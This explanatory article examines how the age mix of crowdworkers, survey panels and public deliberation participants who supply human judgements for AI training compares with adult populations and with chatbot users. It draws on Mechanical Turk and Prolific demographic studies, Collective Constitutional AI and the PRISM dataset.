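# The Ages of the People Whose Judgements Train AI: Crowdwork Platforms, Survey Panels and Public Deliberation Tools

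## How human judgements shape AI systems, and what an age skew is

An AI chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It can give both good and bad replies to the same question, and nothing in this training makes it favour the ones people would want. Developers therefore collect human judgements, and most pay people to compare replies. A few projects have also asked members of the public to help write the principles a model should follow.

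The people who supply these judgements are far fewer than those who use the finished product, and their ages rarely match those of the adult population, with paid groups mostly younger. How much this matters depends on how the judgements influence the model, where the people come from, and which population the developer hopes to serve.

### From one comparison to a changed chatbot

People who are paid to judge AI outputs or label text are usually called raters. A rater might see a request for advice on telling one's parents about a lost job, along with two replies, one a brisk numbered list and the other longer and warmer. If the rater picks the list, the developer stores the request, both replies and the choice as a record called a preference label.

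Human feedback datasets often contain no information about the person who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists missing rater identities and demographics among the gaps in existing datasets. Anyone who wants to know the raters' ages usually has to look elsewhere.

The developer next uses many thousands of labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Training adjusts it until the replies that raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. Developers usually relate choices to scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so training fits a single set of scores to all raters,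 even when they disagree.

In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. After enough rounds, the chatbot may give brisk numbered lists to people who never rated anything, on subjects no rater saw. Some developers leave out the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the labels, a technique called direct preference optimisation. The labels still come from the same raters, so any age skew among them remains.

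For PRISM, a research collection, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants saw up to four replies to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. Researchers can derive simple preferences from these ratings, but cannot recover the ratings from preferences. Each rating also links to a profile of the participant that includes age, so researchers can examine whether older and younger people want different things.

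### From public votes to a constitution

The other route starts from general principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) set out to train a model on rules that the public had drafted. The project was a collaboration between the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum, selecting them to represent the adult population by age, gender, income and geography.

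These people used a modified version of Polis, a website where participants propose short statements and vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each other's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement, before adding one. The group contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a chatbot could not act on, which left 275 statements. They ranked these by group-aware consensus, a score that favours statements supported across groups that vote differently. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list, and merged those that overlapped. The result was a constitution, a written list of principles for training or guiding an AI model. Both the age mix of the voters and the researchers'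 choices about what to keep and combine influenced the text.

In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, a model revises its own draft replies using the principles. An AI system, rather than a paid rater, then judges which of two replies fits a principle better, and those judgements train a reward model, as in the first route.

However, people's general principles may not match their choices between actual replies. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important they found qualities such as factuality and creativity, and later asked which qualities had decided their choice of model in a conversation. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly, which the researchers suggest the topics, the models or the design of the task may partly explain. Even so, evidence that older and younger adults choose different replies would not show that they would write different constitutions,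 or the reverse.

### Where the people come from

Developers and researchers recruit participants from four main kinds of source. On a crowdwork marketplace, a buyer posts a paid task and registered workers decide whether to take it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which closed in September 2026, was the best-known example. Prolific, a marketplace popular with academic researchers, supplied all of PRISM's participants. Unless the buyer sets limits, the age mix depends on who has registered and who gets to the task first.

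People sign up for an opt-in survey panel, and the company running it invites them to complete questionnaires until it has filled the buyer's targets, which may include a set number of people in each age group. PureSpectrum supplies participants of this kind. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, instead recruits members of its American Trends Panel from randomly selected addresses.

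Specialist labelling firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit and manage raters for developers, who buy the finished labels and may never learn the raters' ages. People join volunteer deliberation tools, of which Polis is the most familiar in AI work, because an organiser, a news outlet or a friend has sent them a link. The organiser may not ask their age.

The age mix depends on how people come to take part, and the software they use has little effect. Huang and colleagues used Polis, which has traditionally relied on volunteers, but they recruited participants through a survey company. The ages in that project are therefore not evidence of who would have joined an open Polis page.

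A platform's pool is everyone it can offer a task to, while a sample is the group that takes part in one study. PRISM required a laptop or desktop computer and English, and took 70 minutes on average. Conditions like these can make a sample older or younger than the pool.

The paid platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific both set a minimum age of 18, and Kirk and colleagues also checked participants' ages before the survey began. Age figures for paid raters therefore describe only adults, and a fair comparison needs population figures that also exclude children.

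### Measuring an age skew

An age skew is the difference between the age mix of a pool or sample and that of a stated reference population, the group whose views the sample ought to reflect. A simple measure is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of the sample in an age band ÷ share of the reference population in that band

A ratio of 1 means the age band has its proportionate share, 2 means it has twice that share, and 0.5 means it has half. Kirk and colleagues use the same calculation, which they call the "over-representation factor", to compare a group's share of the conversations on a topic with its expected share.

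The most recent U.S. population estimates come from the Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). The country had about 269.8 million adults in July 2025. Dividing the number in each age group by that total gives 11.8% aged 18 to 24, 34.1% aged 25 to 44, 30.1% aged 45 to 64, and 24.0% aged 65 or over.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 raters, 250 are aged 18 to 24 and 30 are 65 or over. The youngest band makes up 25% of the sample and 11.8% of adults, a ratio of 2.1. The oldest makes up 3% of the sample and 24.0% of adults, a ratio of 0.13, so it has about an eighth of its proportionate share. A researcher could correct for this by weighting, but each of the 30 older raters would then count about eight times, which would also magnify that person's idiosyncrasies.

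This measure can mislead in three ways. Children make up 21% of the US population, so leaving them in the reference population raises every adult ratio by about a quarter. Wide age bands can hide a skew, since everyone in a sample's 45-to-64 band could be in their late forties. Small samples also vary by chance. A random draw of 50 adults should contain about 12 people aged 65 or over, but anything from 6 to 18 would be unremarkable, and those counts correspond to ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to roughly 0.9 to 1.1.

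The age distribution of the population also changes, so a study from 2020 should be compared with the 2020 population. People aged 65 or over made up 21.6% of US adults in April 2020, by the Census Bureau's count, and 24.0% five years later.

### Adults in general, or chatbot users?

A developer might reasonably want raters who resemble its chatbot's users, who are much younger than adults as a whole. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The study covered 1.58 million messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI. Among users who had given their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

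OpenAI has since made this research a regular series, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) extends it to September 2026. The marketing agency Thrive Agency reproduces the monthly age figures up to March 2026, when people aged 18 to 24 sent 30.3% of messages and those aged 25 to 34 sent 35.8%. People aged 35 to 44 sent 18.6%, those aged 45 to 54 sent 9.1%, those aged 55 to 64 sent 3.7%, and those aged 65 and over sent 2.4%.

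These bands combine neatly into the Census Bureau's, so the invented sample can stand beside both populations.

| Age band | US adults, July 2025 | ChatGPT messages worldwide, March 2026 | Invented sample | Ratio to US adults | Ratio to ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 11.8% | 30.3% | 25% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 25–44 | 34.1% | 54.4% | 55% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 45–64 | 30.1% | 12.8% | 17% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
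| 65+ | 24.0% | 2.4% | 3% | 0.13 | 1.3 |

The sample is very young compared with US adults, but close to proportionate, and if anything slightly old, compared with ChatGPT's traffic. The claim that a group of raters "skews young" therefore has no definite meaning unless its author names the reference population.

The message figures measure activity, so one person who sends fifty messages a day counts as much as fifty people who send one each. They cover users worldwide, but only those who reported an age. They also leave out company accounts, where working adults in their forties and fifties may be more common. The series excludes anyone with a declared age under 18 (OpenAI, 2026).

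A survey can count people instead of messages. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 66% of those aged 18 to 29 used chatbots, against 61% at 30 to 49, 42% at 50 to 64 and 23% at 65 and over. Each group's share of all users also depends on its size. People aged 65 and over are 24.0% of US adults, and 49% of all adults use chatbots, so people aged 65 and over make up about 11% of adult chatbot users in the US. The same calculation gives about 7% for daily users.

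The oldest band could be 24%, 11%, 7% or 2.4% of the reference population, depending on whether the developer chooses US adults, US chatbot users, daily users or ChatGPT's worldwide traffic. The share also depends on the product. Pew Research Center found a fairly small age gap for Microsoft's Copilot, which 17% of adults under 30 and 10% of those 65 and over used, while Claude was used by 10% of the younger group and 1% of the older.

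One reason to match raters to current users is that they are the people who will read the replies. But if older adults stay away partly because chatbots suit them badly, a developer who does this will keep collecting the preferences of people the product already suits. The case for including all adults is stronger when the public helps write a model's principles, because developers can present the resulting constitution as representing people who have never opened a chatbot. Huang and colleagues argue that any such project must specify its public, and they chose US adults for theirs.

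User populations are also changing faster than national ones. In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 33% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 4% of those 65 and over, a ratio of about eight to one. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 19%, or about three to one, though the wording of the question had changed. People aged 35 and over also sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages, up from 27.3% in April 2025 to 33.8% in March 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that their share rose in almost every country over the year to mid-2026, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. A group of raters that matched the ages of ChatGPT's users in 2023 would be younger than its users now.

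## Mechanical Turk's young workforce, 2005 to 2026

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in November 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Buyers, whom Amazon called requesters, split a job into small tasks and set a price for each, from one cent for something quick to a few dollars for transcribing audio (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010, *Who are the Crowdworkers?*). Amazon advertised the service for surveys, content moderation and labelling machine-learning training data, such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs.

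Amazon published no breakdown of Mechanical Turk workers' ages, so researchers asked workers in questionnaires posted as paid tasks. Their figures come from the self-reported ages of workers who chose to answer.

### Why younger adults joined

Ross and colleagues estimated that Mechanical Turk workers earned just under $2 an hour on average in late 2009. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, published in 2016, reported that 52% of US workers on the platform earned less than $5 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25. Work at that rate mostly suits people who have spare time and no better-paid way to use it.

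In early 2008, Panos Ipeirotis, a researcher at New York University, asked Mechanical Turk workers why they did the tasks. Most mentioned money, though very few said it was the only reason. Others took part for fun or to kill time. In a larger survey two years later, most workers spent a day or less per week on the site and completed 20 to 100 tasks, often for less than $20. The typical American workers in these early surveys were parents at home, office workers on a coffee break, students, and people who had lost income in the recession.

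Some people joined Mechanical Turk for reasons that have little to do with youth. Krystal Kauffman, a former worker, joined in 2015 after a serious illness made working from home necessary. Kauffman writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that the work was also pitched at carers, single parents and people with disabilities. Krista Pawloski, who later became an organiser for the workers' group Turkopticon, started in 2008 on maternity leave and went full time in 2012 after losing a job, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

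Pew Research Center's breakdown by age is the clearest evidence that Mechanical Turk suited younger people better. Of workers over 50, 73% made less than $5 an hour, compared with 46% of those under 30. The older workers may have been slower, which would have lowered their hourly wage because requesters paid by the task, or they may have picked tasks that paid less. Younger workers also depended on the site more. It provided most or all of the income of 30% of those aged 18 to 29, 22% of those aged 30 to 49, and 17% of those aged 50 and over.

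Internet habits explain part of the skew. Even in 2017, only 67% of older Americans were online, and they spent less time online than younger adults. But Ipeirotis found in 2010 that workers were younger than internet users as a whole. None of these surveys could show why older people who had never joined stayed away, so the link between low pay and a young workforce remains a plausible inference.

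### The first surveys, and the arrival of Indian workers

Ipeirotis published the first results in *Mechanical Turk* (2008), a post on the blog Behind the Enemy Lines. Of the 300 workers surveyed, 76% lived in the United States and 8% in India. The post describes them as close to the general online population, with perhaps a slight bias towards the young.

A later working paper, Ipeirotis's *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), suggests the bias was less slight. It reports that in the earlier surveys 54% of workers were between 21 and 35, compared with 22% of the general population, a representation ratio of about 2.5. The paper does not define "general population". If the 22% counts children, who were then about a quarter of Americans, the ratio against adults alone is just under 2.

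At first, only workers with a US bank account could receive cash, and everyone else was paid in Amazon gift cards. Amazon then began paying workers in India in rupees. *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), another post on Ipeirotis's blog, attributes the change in the workforce to the rupee payments and the recession. In February 2010 Ipeirotis paid 1,000 workers ten cents each to answer a new survey, and found that 46.8% were in the United States and 34% in India. Workers in both countries were younger than internet users in general, especially in India.

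Ross and colleagues followed the change more closely, by combining Ipeirotis's two surveys from 2008 with four of their own from 2009. Between November 2008, when 1,010 people answered, and November 2009, when 733 did, the Indian share rose from 5% to 36%. The average age of all workers fell from 32.9 to 31.6. Within each country, the averages moved like this:

| Average age | Nov 2008 | May 2009 | Aug 2009 | Nov 2009 |
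|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workers | 33.6 | 34.3 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Indian workers | 28.5 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 26.4 |

American workers were nearly two years older at the end of the period than at the start, but the workforce as a whole had become younger because a larger share of it was Indian. If Indians had still been 5% of workers in November 2009, with each group's ages as they were that month, the overall average age would have been about 34. The comparison is not exact, since Ipeirotis paid one cent per answer and Ross and colleagues paid ten, which could have attracted different people. Even so, buyers who accepted workers from any country in 2009 got younger workers than those who accepted only Americans.

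Pew Research Center examined a week of activity on Mechanical Turk and found that academics restricted 39% of their task groups to workers in the United States, while businesses restricted 16% of theirs. Academic surveys may therefore understate how young and international the workers on commercial labelling jobs were.

### Larger measurements, 2015 to 2020

Pew Research Center reported in 2016 that 88% of US workers on Mechanical Turk were 49 or younger, compared with 66% of employed adults. People aged 50 and over were therefore about a third as common among these workers as among employed adults. The gap would have been wider in a comparison with all adults, because most retired people are not counted among employed adults.

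The longest-running survey began in March 2015. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a new questionnaire every 15 minutes and paid five cents for about 30 seconds' work. Each questionnaire went to one worker, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. By the end of July 2017 they had 84,511 responses from 39,461 people, about three-quarters of them in the United States.

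They compared birth years with those of Americans aged 18 to 67. About 20% of workers were born after 1990, 60% after 1980 and 80% after 1970. The shares for the population were 20%, 40% and 60%. Subtracting each figure from the next shows where the skew lay:

| Year of birth | Workers | US population aged 18–67 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1990 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 1981–1990 | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
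| 1971–1980 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 1970 or earlier | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

Mechanical Turk's excess of young workers was among people in their mid-twenties to mid-thirties, who were roughly twice as common on the platform as in the population. The youngest adults were not overrepresented. The comparison leaves out everyone over 67, so it understates the shortage of older workers.

*Recruiting Older Adults Online* (Gautam, Roggina and colleagues, 2018) did include the oldest group. The team worked for CloudResearch, which provided researchers with software for running studies on Mechanical Turk, and drew on the company's database of more than 200,000 workers.

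| Age | Mechanical Turk | US adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 67.1% | 36.2% | 1.9 |
| 40–59 | 27.1% | 34.5% | 0.8 |
| 60 and over | 5.8% | 29.3% | 0.2 |

CloudResearch asked workers for their date of birth on several occasions and admitted to its age-restricted studies only those whose answers agreed, a check that is not possible with a single survey. The 984 respondents in an independent health study, *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* (2018), were also young, on average 19.9 years younger than a national sample.

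Two years later, in 2020, the age mix had changed little. About 37% of US workers were in their thirties, 17% in their forties and 11% in their fifties, according to CloudResearch figures in Moss and Litman's *Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. However, Moss's *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures* (2021) found that the share aged 18 to 24 rose between 2016 and 2020. That rise made the workforce less representative of the US population, although other changes over those years, such as a falling share of white workers, made it more representative.

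### Registered workers, active workers and busy workers

Amazon advertised access to more than 500,000 workers. That number included people who had signed up once and never returned, and it is a poor guide to who would see a task posted at a given time. Difallah and colleagues estimated the size of the working population with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

An ecologist catches some animals, marks them and lets them go. A second catch will contain some of the marked ones. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, then the first catch was probably about a fifth of the whole population. For catches of n₁ and n₂ animals with m in common, the estimate is:

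N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

The survey had answers from 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June. Of these, 593 people answered in both months, which gives an estimated population of about 13,400.

The formula assumes that no workers leave between samples. When Difallah and colleagues compared months that were further apart, they found fewer workers in common and got a higher estimate, as would happen if workers were leaving. They therefore added a constant rate of leaving, and the best fit had half the workers gone after 404 days. They give the half-life more loosely as 12 to 18 months. With a half-life of 404 days, about 29% of a group of workers would remain after two years and 4% after five.

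This turnover helps explain why the workforce stayed young for so long. If the same people had stayed, their average age would have risen by a year every year. Instead, newcomers kept replacing them, at an average of 5,906 a month in the United States between 2016 and 2020, by CloudResearch's count. The turnover also means that most people in an age survey will soon have left the platform. Difallah and colleagues may have overestimated turnover, because they could observe only who answered their questionnaire. A worker who got bored with the questionnaire but carried on with other tasks would have seemed to have left.

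A second assumption of the formula, that every worker is equally likely to turn up, was much further from the truth. Some people answered almost every month, and far more answered only once. The regulars tend to appear in both catches, which increases the overlap and makes the population look too small. If a worker's chance of taking part is a, the expected overlap becomes:

m = (n₁ × n₂ ÷ N) × (1 + variance of a ÷ (mean of a)²)

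When everyone has the same chance, the variance is zero and the simple formula holds. The more unequal the chances, the worse the undercount.

Difallah and colleagues estimated how unequal the chances were from the number of times each worker had answered over the 28 months. The curve they fitted to these counts implied that 78% of workers had never answered, so the 39,461 who had would be 22% of a total of about 178,800. Around 2,450 of that total would be available at any moment. The total depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and two other methods gave a minimum of 97,579 and a range of 125,000 to 130,000. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) estimated that there were 250,000 or more workers worldwide.

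Difallah and colleagues found that people who answered the survey often were slightly older than the rest. Each extra year of age raised the odds of taking part by about 0.6%, so the survey overstated the share of older workers by at most 10% of that share. The true pool was therefore a little younger than the birth years suggest. This correction is based on comparing regular respondents with occasional ones, so it applies to the unseen 78% only if the same trend continues among them.

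Ross and colleagues had also checked whether people who like surveys might differ from people who label images. In November 2009, 54.2% of their respondents did surveys more often than any other task, and this group was similar in age to the workers who mostly did something else. This makes it more reasonable to apply the survey ages to labelling work, though the check was small and came early in the platform's history.

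The amount of work each person did also matters, because developers who pay by the task get the most labels from the busiest workers. In Pew Research Center's survey, 21% of US workers spent under five hours a week on the site, and 24% spent 21 hours or more. The quarter who earned most or all of their income there were younger: 49% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 38% of workers with other substantial income. These figures imply that about 41% of all workers were under 30. If each worker in the younger quarter did four times as much as each of the others, people under 30 would have done about 44% of the work. Unequal activity therefore skewed the labels somewhat further towards young people, but most of the skew was already present in the workforce.

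Time of day could also change who took a task. In Difallah and colleagues' survey, the American share of respondents fell from about 90% at midnight GMT to about 45% at 10 a.m., when more Indians were working. Indian workers were a bit younger than Americans, so posting the same job at a different hour could attract a younger group. Many requesters also accepted only workers with a record of approved tasks. Robinson and colleagues found that most US workers were new each year but that researchers kept using the same small part of the pool.

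### Older than students, but short of people over 60

Psychologists choosing between Mechanical Turk and undergraduates had a good reason to prefer Mechanical Turk, despite its age skew. They had relied on undergraduates for decades, and critics had questioned how well second-year students represented people in general. Moss and Litman present the platform as an improvement because a large part of its workforce was in its thirties, forties or fifties. Unlike a class of twenty-year-olds, a sample with a wide spread of ages also lets researchers test whether age affects the answers.

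The argument is weaker for anyone who wants the views of adults in general. Gautam and colleagues reported that 80,000 to 85,000 workers were active in any given year. If 5.8% of those were 60 or over, the platform had fewer than 5,000 of them in a year, and a requester would find only some of them at work in a given week. Gautam and colleagues called it "very difficult" to recruit a large sample from this group. They also had a commercial interest in saying so, because CloudResearch sold access to another source, Prime Panels, in which 25.9% of US participants were 60 or over. But the shortage is not in doubt, because surveys by people with no such interest show the same pattern.

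Gautam and colleagues also raise the possibility that the older people who joined were unusual for their age. A 65-year-old who chose to spend evenings on five-cent tasks may have been more at ease with computers than most people of that age, or more in need of money. Men were certainly underrepresented, making up only about 30% of workers aged 50 or over. Researchers can correct for that with weights because the balance of men and women in the population is known, but they cannot do the same for people's inclination to do online piecework.

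### The closure, and who supplies raters now

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers could keep using it, but Amazon planned no new features, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. On 25 August, Annie Palmer reported for CNBC that the whole service would close, and The Next Web relayed the story. In its notice, Amazon gave no reason beyond an unspecified "assessment".

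The shutdown took effect on 30 September (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Amazon also removed Mechanical Turk's workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two services that developers had used to order labels and human checks of AI output.

Pawloski told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years, as Amazon spent less on it and workers moved to its rivals. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland estimated that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI models to complete tasks. Buyers can learn little from a worker's age about whose judgement they have received if the worker submitted a chatbot's answer.

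Demand for human judgements has outlasted Mechanical Turk. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models, but it gives no ages for their workers. Surge AI also supplies raters. Outsiders could survey Mechanical Turk workers because anyone with a requester account could post a questionnaire and pay a few cents for each reply. With labelling firms, the public knows only what the firms or their customers disclose about their workers. Prolific is easier to study because researchers can recruit its participants directly and select them by age.

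## Prolific and the use of age quotas, 2018 to 2026

Prolific, which opened in 2014, requires researchers to pay a minimum hourly rate. By 2021, privacy and security researchers were using Prolific about twice as often as Mechanical Turk, according to *Replication* (Tang, Birrell and Lerner, 2022).

The minimum payment did not bring in an older workforce. Prolific warns in *What are the advantages and limitations of an online sample?* that, as of summer 2018, a study open to almost anyone would probably attract slightly more women than men, and a younger and more educated group than the researcher might expect. It gives no age figures but says its participants are older than the students who take part in much university research. The median study of about 100 people fills in two to two and a half hours, so the sample depends heavily on who is online at the time. A Monday morning launch reaches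 more shift workers, students and people without a job than a Monday evening one.

In February 2022, Tang and colleagues put the same questions to three groups of 800 people in the United States. The first group came from Mechanical Turk. The second came from Prolific, with equal numbers of men and women but no age quotas. The third came through Prolific's "representative sample" option, which sets age quotas. The researchers compared all three groups with a 2019 Pew Research Center survey weighted to match US adults.

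| Age | US adults (Pew) | Mechanical Turk | Prolific, no age quotas | Prolific, age quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 22% | 45% | 23% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 66% | 43% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 26% | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| 65+ | 20% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Without age quotas, Prolific and Mechanical Turk both had about a tenth as many people aged 65 or over as a proportionate sample would. Adults under 30 had a representation ratio of about 2.3 on Prolific and 1.1 on Mechanical Turk, where people in their thirties and forties were overrepresented. A buyer who moved from Mechanical Turk to Prolific in early 2022 without setting age limits would probably have got younger raters.

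The most recent figure is from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants without quotas on 28 July 2026 and found that 17.4% were 55 or over. That age group makes up between 38% and 39% of adults in both the United States and England and Wales, so the ratio of its share of the sample to its share of adults was about 0.45. The survey opened during the British morning, and 71% of those who answered lived in the UK, 24% in the US and the rest in Canada. Within each country, the sample differed only modestly from Prolific's active pool on most characteristics.

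The 2026 sample looks older than the one from 2022, in which only 11% were 50 or over. But the earlier sample was American and the later one mostly British, so the pool may have aged, or British participants may be older than American ones.

### The TikTok video of July 2021

On 23 July 2021 Sarah Frank, who had recently left high school, posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn extra money. The video had 4.1 million views within a month, according to Futurism's *Thousands of Scientific Studies Disrupted by TikTok Teen*. In *We recently went viral on TikTok*, a post on Prolific's blog, Charalambides (2021) reported that about 30,000 people signed up, with a heavy skew towards women in their twenties.

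A member of the Stanford Behavioral Lab wrote on Prolific's forum that the US pool had jumped from 40,000 to 80,000 people. In many of the lab's studies, perhaps 85% of participants were now women, and the average age was around 21. The psychologist Hannah Schechter eventually traced the surge to the video.

An average age of 21 suggests that newcomers took most of the places in the lab's studies. If existing members averaged 32 and newcomers 21, equal numbers of each would have produced an average of 26.5. An average close to 21 would require newcomers to have taken nearly all the places, which could easily happen on a site where most places went to whoever claimed them first. However, this was one lab's informal report, and Prolific published no average age for the whole pool.

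Women supplied about 50% of responses before the video, according to Prolific's figures. Their share rose to 75% for a few days and had fallen back to about 60% by the time Phelim Bradley, a co-founder of Prolific, spoke to The Verge. Bradley estimated that the surge had disrupted about 4,600 studies, a third of those active at the time, but thought researchers could salvage the vast majority (Boing Boing, *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies*, 2021).

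Until then Prolific had left researchers to control the make-up of their samples with filters. Charalambides apologised and said the company would credit the platform fees for any study since 24 July in which fewer than 25% of participants were male. Prolific also made its representative samples free for a time and added a filter for the date a participant had joined. It promised an easier way to balance samples. Prolific's *What if I launch a study with no prescreening filters applied?* describes the one it later offered, which recruits equal numbers of men and women. Prolific now has a more general "quota sample" option for balancing demographic groups.

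Most of these early remedies dealt with sex. A study with equal numbers of men and women, all aged about 21, would not have qualified for the credit. Seven months later, Tang and colleagues balanced their sample by gender, but 45% of it was still under 30. Some of those people may have joined because of the video, though the surge seems largely to have passed by the end of 2023. Recruiting for the PRISM dataset that November, Kirk and colleagues counted 38,114 fluent English speakers in the US pool, close to the 40,000 that the Stanford lab had seen before the video.

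A developer who collected preference labels in August 2021 without filters could have bought the judgements of a much younger group than in June.

### How a representative sample fills its places

Cho (2019), in *Representative Samples Tool is Officially Live!*, announced in July 2019 that any Prolific customer could order a sample matched to the US or UK census. It is a quota sample, which means that Prolific sets a number of places for each group and closes the group once they are full. The standard version works as follows:

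1. Prolific sorts participants by the date of birth, sex and ethnicity they have given. Five age bands (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, and 55 and over), two sexes and five ethnic groups make 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 subgroups.
2. Each subgroup gets one place, however small it is.
3. Prolific divides the remaining places according to each subgroup's share of the national population, and rounds to whole people.
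4. Participants take the places open to their subgroup, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis.
5. If some places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can choose to "reallocate" them. This removes the age limit from every empty place. Prolific tries to keep the balance of sex and ethnicity, and may move a place to another sex or ethnic group to do so.

The guaranteed places in the second step slightly favour the young when the sample is small. In a sample of 300, there are 50 guaranteed places, ten for each age band. People aged 55 and over are about 38% of US adults, so their proportionate share would be 114 places. If Prolific applies its rules as written, they get 10 + 0.38 × 250 = 105 places, or 35%. In a sample of 1,000, they get about 37%.

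Quotas made recruitment slower and more expensive for Tang and colleagues. Their representative sample took 49 hours to fill and cost $2,784, while the sample balanced only by gender took two and a half hours and cost $1,600. Prolific no longer charges extra for representative samples, but still expects them to take two to four days.

Age quotas can produce a sample whose ages closely match the population's. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on persuasion and flattery by voice chatbots, used a UK quota sample of 616 people, 38.0% of them aged 55 or over. In the 2021 census, 39.2% of adults were in that age group, and every age band in the sample is within about one percentage point of its share of the adult population. The study's own comparison with the census shows every age band in the sample as too large, the oldest by seven percentage points, but the census percentages it uses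 add up to only 79%, evidently because they are shares of a population that includes children.

### Places that older people do not fill

Kirk and colleagues ordered samples of 300 people each from the US and the UK for PRISM, and both were less representative than planned. They say this was partly because Prolific reassigns places that take too long to fill, such as those for people aged 65 and over. A cyberattack also interrupted some participants, and their places went to other people from the same groups.

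They then tried to correct the samples by selecting participants to match the census. This reduced the UK sample to 243 people and the US sample to 230, and the UK sample still had too few people over 65. The original UK sample had been fairly close to the census, especially with the 55–64 and 65+ bands combined, because extra white participants in the younger band made up for the shortage in the older one.

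Prolific's current quotas would allow the same thing, because their top age band is 55 and over. A sample in which everyone in that band was in their late fifties would still count as a perfect match.

The shortage of older people was worse in a larger sample. For an experiment on trust in AI search results, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) used 4,927 US participants from Prolific and described them as representative of the population. Only 8.9% were 65 or over, against 22.0% of US adults, a ratio of 0.4. People aged 55 to 64 were much closer to their share of the adult population, at 14.6% against 16.5%, while those aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented, at 24.5% against 17.5%. Li and Aral attribute these differences to Prolific's difficulty in filling less common groups in such a large sample. An earlier Prolific guide, *How to create a representative sample*, gave a maximum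 of around 1,500 people for the US. The limit is now 4,500, which is still smaller than Li and Aral's sample.

Prolific measures the accuracy of a finished sample in a way that can hide a shortage of older people. Each participant in a standard sample has three requirements to meet, one each for age, sex and ethnicity:

accuracy = requirements met ÷ (3 × number of participants)

A hypothetical sample of 1,000 has 380 places for people aged 55 and over. After 48 hours it is 90% full, a level Prolific says most samples reach, and in the worst case all 100 empty places are for the oldest band. The researcher reallocates them, and younger people of the right sex and ethnicity fill them. The sample has then met 2,900 of its 3,000 requirements for age, sex and ethnicity, an accuracy of 96.7%, but it has 280 people aged 55 and over instead of 380, a shortfall of more than a quarter. A researcher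 who cares about age should therefore check the finished sample's age distribution.

Accounts differ on whether Prolific matches its samples to the population on combinations of traits. Kirk and colleagues, who collected data in late 2023, report that it did not match "intersectional" proportions, such as the share of the population who are Black women aged 18 to 24. Prolific's current instructions describe places for these combinations. The company updated its age bands and population shares in February 2024, but this may not explain the difference, because its earlier guide also described subgroups based on all three traits.

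Combinations of age, sex and ethnicity are hard to match in a small sample. Kirk and colleagues point out that matching them exactly can require a fraction of a person, such as 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24. When they tried to correct their samples, they also found no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The standard quotas also ignore how age combines with education or politics, so the older participants could all have degrees. Prolific offers a version with quotas for political affiliation, but it usually leaves out ethnicity, and neither version has a quota for education.

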